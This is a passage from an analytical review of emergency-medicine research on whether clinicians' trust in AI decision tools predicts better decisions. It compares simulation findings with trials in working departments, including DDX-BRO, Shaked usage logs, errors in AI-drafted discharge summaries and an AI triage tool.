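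For example, suppose a typical clinician's accuracy rises from 55.8% to 64.4% with AI, and trust is unrelated to unaided accuracy. If β₃ is 0.2, a clinician whose trust is one standard deviation above average gains about 13 percentage points, and one whose trust is one standard deviation below average gains about 4. If β₃ is zero, both clinicians' log odds improve by the same amount. The full analysis would also include experience and specialty, each with its own interaction with AI, so that differences between residents and senior clinicians aren't mistaken for an effect of trust.

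Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used a related approach with 667 people who solved reasoning problems. They estimated each person's ability alone and with AI separately, adjusting for the difficulty of each problem. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI but not alone. They also found that less able people gained the most from AI, which Yu and colleagues did not find among radiologists. The tasks were very different, so both results could be right.

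A second model would cover only the cases in which the AI contradicted the clinician's first answer:

log odds of switching = γ₀ + γ₁Rightᵢⱼ + γ₂Trustᵢ + γ₃(Rightᵢⱼ × Trustᵢ) + clinician and case differences

Rightᵢⱼ is ½ when the advice is right and −½ when it is wrong. If γ₂ is positive and γ₃ is zero, clinicians who trust the AI more switch more often but are no better at telling good advice from bad. If γ₃ is positive, they are also better at choosing which advice to accept.

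Neither model can show that raising a clinician's trust would improve her decisions, because the study doesn't assign trust at random. Researchers could randomly vary something that affects trust, such as whether clinicians see the AI's past accuracy, but this information might also improve decisions directly. The study could still show whether ratings predict better decisions. Under the assumptions in the second table, an observed correlation near zero among 90 clinicians would rule out a true correlation above about 0.35. The trauma experiment could not have ruled that out.

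## Whether simulation results hold in working emergency departments

The main trials in working emergency departments measured what happened to patients, how often doctors opened the AI tool and which of its errors they missed. None compared each clinician's opinion of a tool with how much that clinician's decisions improved. The results suggest that gains seen in simulation can disappear in practice, but that clinicians still overlook AI errors, as they do in simulation.

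### A diagnostic tool in four Swiss emergency departments

The strongest evidence comes from DDX-BRO, a randomised trial in four emergency departments. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which tested Isabel Pro, software that lists possible diagnoses from a patient's signs and symptoms. In an earlier meta-analysis, its suggestions were the most accurate of any such program. Each department alternated between periods with and without the software, and the researchers drew lots to assign each department's sequence.

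The trial included 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness between June 2022 and June 2023. The researchers chose these symptoms because they are hard to diagnose, which gave the software more chance to help. Resident doctors entered their findings straight after examining the patient, and study nurses reminded them if they forgot. The residents also discussed every patient with a consultant.

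The researchers counted a diagnosis as possibly poor if, within 14 days, the patient died, needed unplanned medical care or received a different diagnosis, or if the patient unexpectedly went to intensive care within 24 hours. At least one of these events happened to 100 of 559 patients with the software (17.9%) and 119 of 645 without it (18.4%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30), and the interval just excludes the five-point improvement the researchers had planned to detect.

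A smaller improvement in diagnosis could have gone unnoticed, because patients also return to hospital for reasons unrelated to their diagnosis. When consultants reviewed 100 of the records, they found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the patients who met the criteria and 4% of those who didn't. On those figures, about 13% of all patients had a missed chance. If the software had prevented a third of these misses, the share of patients meeting the criteria would have fallen by about 3 points, well within the trial's margin of error.

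The software was supposed to make doctors consider more possibilities, but the records showed little sign of this. With the software, doctors listed at least one alternative to the main diagnosis for 21% of patients, compared with 22% without it. They may have considered other diagnoses and ruled them out before the patient left the department.

Doctors did not use the software for 40 of the 559 patients for whom they were meant to use it. Judging by questionnaires and usage logs, they otherwise used it as intended, but nurses were pressing them to, so their use of it is not evidence that they valued it. The registry entry reproduced in Trials.co's *Digitalized Differential Diagnosis Broadening in Emergency Rooms* (2022) mentions interviews and focus groups with physicians, but the trial's main results include no ratings of trust or usefulness.

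Hautz concluded in the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* that currently available AI will not solve misdiagnosis. The trial cannot support a conclusion that broad, because it tested one program that lists diagnoses and no language models. It also excluded patients in immediate danger, for whom the Emory clinicians said they trusted AI less, so it is only indirect evidence about trauma or sepsis.

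### Conditions that simulations leave out

Hautz and colleagues point out that in a written case, a doctor can only make mistakes of reasoning. The case already contains the relevant facts, whereas in a real department a doctor may never ask about the symptom that matters, and software can't suggest the right diagnosis from findings that nobody has entered. These errors weaken the link between trust and better decisions, because a doctor who trusts the software completely will still make them.

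Interruptions probably also weaken the link between clinicians' trust in a tool and their decisions. A resident looking after four patients may miss the advice because a nurse calls her away, whatever she thinks of the tool. But time pressure could also make trust more influential, because a doctor who has no time to check the advice may rely on her general opinion of the tool. Her decisions could be better or worse as a result.

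Working in a team narrows the difference between clinicians who trust a tool and those who don't. A consultant may suggest a correct diagnosis that a sceptical resident rejected, or catch a wrong one that a trusting resident accepted. Hautz and colleagues think discussions within the team may have reduced the benefit of Isabel Pro. Most simulations leave out this second opinion, so they are likely to overstate both the benefit and the harm of trust in a well-staffed department, though they may be more accurate for a night shift with one doctor.

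Liability gives doctors a reason to act against their own opinion. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI. A doctor might reject a recommendation she trusts because she would have to defend it in court, or follow one she distrusts because overruling the computer would look worse on the record. In both cases, her trust rating predicts her decisions less well.

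Real consequences may not make doctors check AI output more carefully, although the available evidence comes from simulation. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by the language model GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Clinicians may not feel the stakes of an imaginary case, so real stakes could still make them more careful. Training may not be enough to prevent mistakes. In another trial Ashoo describes, physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI were right 76% of the time when they saw error-prone advice, compared with 90% for a control group.

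Of the conditions missing from simulations, only repeated use with feedback should strengthen the link between clinicians' opinions of a tool and the quality of their decisions. A doctor who learns over several months that a tool is usually right about appendicitis and often wrong about elderly patients can adjust her trust accordingly. Her opinion of the tool should then predict much better how well she uses its advice.

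Emergency doctors get little feedback of this kind, though, because their patients go home or move to a ward. In DDX-BRO, the diagnosis had changed by follow-up for 101 of 1,196 patients (8%), and the researchers had to contact patients and check records to learn this. Doctors who hear only about patients who come back will learn about some serious mistakes, but not about wrong diagnoses that another hospital corrected. Using a tool without feedback could even weaken the link between trust and better decisions, if doctors become comfortable with it because they haven't seen anything go wrong.

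### When doctors stop opening the tool

Doctors in a simulation see the AI tool's advice on the screen whether or not they want it, but in a hospital they usually have to open the tool, and they may not do so when they are tired or the waiting room is full.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of Shaked, a system built on several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker with Shaked, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

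Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 0.62 to 0.83). If that hourly decline was steady, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the declines over four weeks and within a shift may have different causes. Use of the tool could have fallen over the four weeks because the novelty wore off. The decline within a shift could come from tiredness or from the work itself, since doctors collect more patients as the hours pass and may spend the end of the shift finishing cases rather than starting new ones.

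Whatever the cause, lower use means a smaller benefit:

gain per patient = share of patients for whom the doctor opens the tool × average gain when she opens it

Suppose a tool improves accuracy by 8.6 points whenever a doctor opens it, which was the average improvement from the recommendations in the trauma experiment. The department gains 5.8 points if doctors open the tool for 68% of patients, but only 2.6 if they open it for 30%. A doctor who found the tool excellent the few times she opened it could honestly give it the top rating for usefulness in both cases, so a survey of her opinion would not detect the loss of more than half the benefit.

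The loss would be smaller if doctors saved the tool for the patients it helped most. There was some sign of this with Shaked, as the odds of doctors using it were about three times higher for radiology consultations. The loss would be larger if tired doctors made more mistakes, because they would be ignoring the tool at the time of day they most needed it.

In July, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported that, according to Shaked's developers, the system had shortened the time needed to admit patients at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. Both accounts could be accurate, because admission time is not the same as total length of stay and the figures may cover different months. But the comparison between units found no reduction close to an hour, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the system should give that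 comparison much more weight.

Researchers planned to measure how useful physicians found a language-model system at Rambam, according to an entry on Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials. If they collected these ratings by name, they could match them with the usage logs to see whether the physicians who liked the system kept opening it late in a shift. Continued use is the first step in any link between physicians' opinions of the system and its benefits.

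### Errors in discharge summaries

The clearest counterpart to the over-reliance seen in simulations comes from a trial of the discharge documents given to families. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model. Doctors reviewed each draft before signing it. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

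| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Doctors corrected | Doctors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder for a doctor to notice than an unsupported statement, because it replaces something she remembers instead of adding something she doesn't. If she wrote "PE" to mean physical examination and the model expanded it to "pulmonary embolism", she would probably notice, but many wrong expansions will be close enough to the right meaning to go unnoticed in a quick reading.

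The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts the model wrote, so a manager who tracked edits would have concluded that they were checking carefully. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the final medical records as seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the others (difference −0.01, from −0.12 to 0.10).

This trial partly fills a gap left by the trauma experiment, whose summaries contained no deliberate errors. Doctors in a real department missed errors in AI summaries, at least in documents they wrote after the urgent decisions were over. Yesil's account includes no ratings by the doctors, so we can't tell whether those who trusted the drafts most missed the most errors. It would have been easy to ask each doctor for a trust rating, but with about one error of any kind for every 1.3 drafts, each doctor would have needed to sign a great many drafts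 for this comparison.

### Higher ratings and faster answers without better diagnoses

Researchers did collect clinicians' opinions in the ALLIANCE trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, but this trial was also a simulation, using rheumatology case scenarios. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives results for 82 physicians from seven hospitals, who diagnosed cases first alone and then with either Prof. Valmed or conventional resources.

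| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct main diagnosis before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct main diagnosis after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Ratings of timeliness and support quality | Higher | Lower |

The physicians were right that the software was quick. They also rated the quality of its support above that of ordinary searching, although it improved their diagnoses no more. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the software alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it. That would fit physicians mostly adopting its answers, but they and the software may have been right on different cases.

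The control group matters for interpreting other simulations. Prof. Valmed produced a decision gain of 11 points compared with physicians working alone, which would have looked like a success by itself. But according to a trial listing on Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except a language model, and it gained 12 points. Many simulated gains come from comparing AI with no help. In a real department, a doctor without AI can look up a guideline or ask a colleague, so the AI has to do better than those.

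Saving nearly two minutes on a difficult case is still useful to an emergency doctor, and the timeliness ratings were a good indicator of the time saved.

### An AI triage tool in three US departments

Some tools appear to change how a working department runs. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) analyses 170,723 visits to three emergency departments in one US health system, in the 180 days before and after each started using an AI triage tool. The tool estimates each patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or admission, and recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 with a written explanation. Nurses can choose a different level.

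After the tool's introduction, nurses placed 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and 39.7% in the middle level, down from 48.8%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 minutes of that 19-minute drop to the tool.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other factors may have contributed to the results. The first department began in May 2021, so its comparison period fell during the pandemic, when the mix of patients was unusual. Some of the researchers also work for the medical technology companies Danaher and Radiometer.

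The figures are for whole departments, so they don't show whether some nurses used the tool much more than others. The same shift in triage levels could occur if every nurse accepted a few more recommendations, or if half the nurses accepted nearly all of them and the rest ignored the tool. Trust would have much chance of predicting who benefits only in the second case. Moving patients to less urgent levels is also good only if those patients really were less ill, and neither the shorter stays nor the change in levels shows that they were.

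A hospital may keep such a tool for financial reasons, whatever the nurses think of it. The departments handled 9.6% more visits, and their estimated operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most hospital costs are treated as fixed, but by only $0.9 million if the cost per visit is assumed to be constant.

### Which simulated findings have a counterpart in practice

Few AI tools for emergency care have reached the stage where researchers could check whether simulation results hold in working departments. A 2025 scoping review by Kareemi and colleagues, summarised by The SGEM (2025), an emergency medicine research podcast, covered 605 studies of AI decision support published from 2010 to 2023. The most common aim was to predict patient outcomes (45%). Of the 605 studies, 79% used past records, and fewer than 3% had reached clinical use or monitoring afterwards. The reviewers found no published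 randomised trials in live emergency departments.

Most of this research therefore measures how well the model performs rather than how clinicians perform with it. Even in the review by Saleem and colleagues, which looked at tools closer to real use, the main performance figure was how well a model ranked patients by risk, and a model can do that very well without changing any decisions.

| Finding in simulations | Counterpart in working departments |
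|---|---|
| AI advice can improve decisions | Not found in DDX-BRO, which tested lists of diagnoses and not treatment advice |
| Clinicians accept some wrong AI output | Found: doctors missed 16 of 22 wrong expansions in discharge summaries |
| Clinicians often decide without the advice | Found: use of Shaked fell to 30% |
| Clinicians rate a tool highly without becoming more accurate | Untested: the trials of Isabel Pro and Shaked have no published ratings to compare with their results |
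| Explanations add little to the effect of advice | Untested: the triage tool always gave an explanation |
| Clinicians who trust a tool more gain more from it | Untested, and barely tested in simulation |

Two simulation findings have a clear counterpart in working emergency departments. Both concern clinicians' behaviour, and both make AI less helpful than its accuracy would suggest. The evidence that AI improves decisions is weaker in these departments than in simulations. However, Isabel Pro is an older kind of program, and a more accurate tool that doctors kept using might do better.

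Testing in a working department whether residents' trust predicts how much diagnostic software helps them would take a very large trial. Suppose researchers repeated DDX-BRO with 30 patients per resident in each condition and asked each resident to rate their trust in the software. If 18% of patients met the criteria for a poor diagnosis, the estimate of one resident's gain would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If residents' true gains had a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.5 with trust, detecting the link would take about 400 residents and 24,000 patients, 20 times as many patients as the original trial.

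Researchers could study trust and use in working emergency departments, and decision quality in simulation. Hospital software already records who opens a tool and when, so they can test at little expense whether trust predicts use. They can then use simulated cases with known right answers to test whether the people who use the tool most make better decisions with it.
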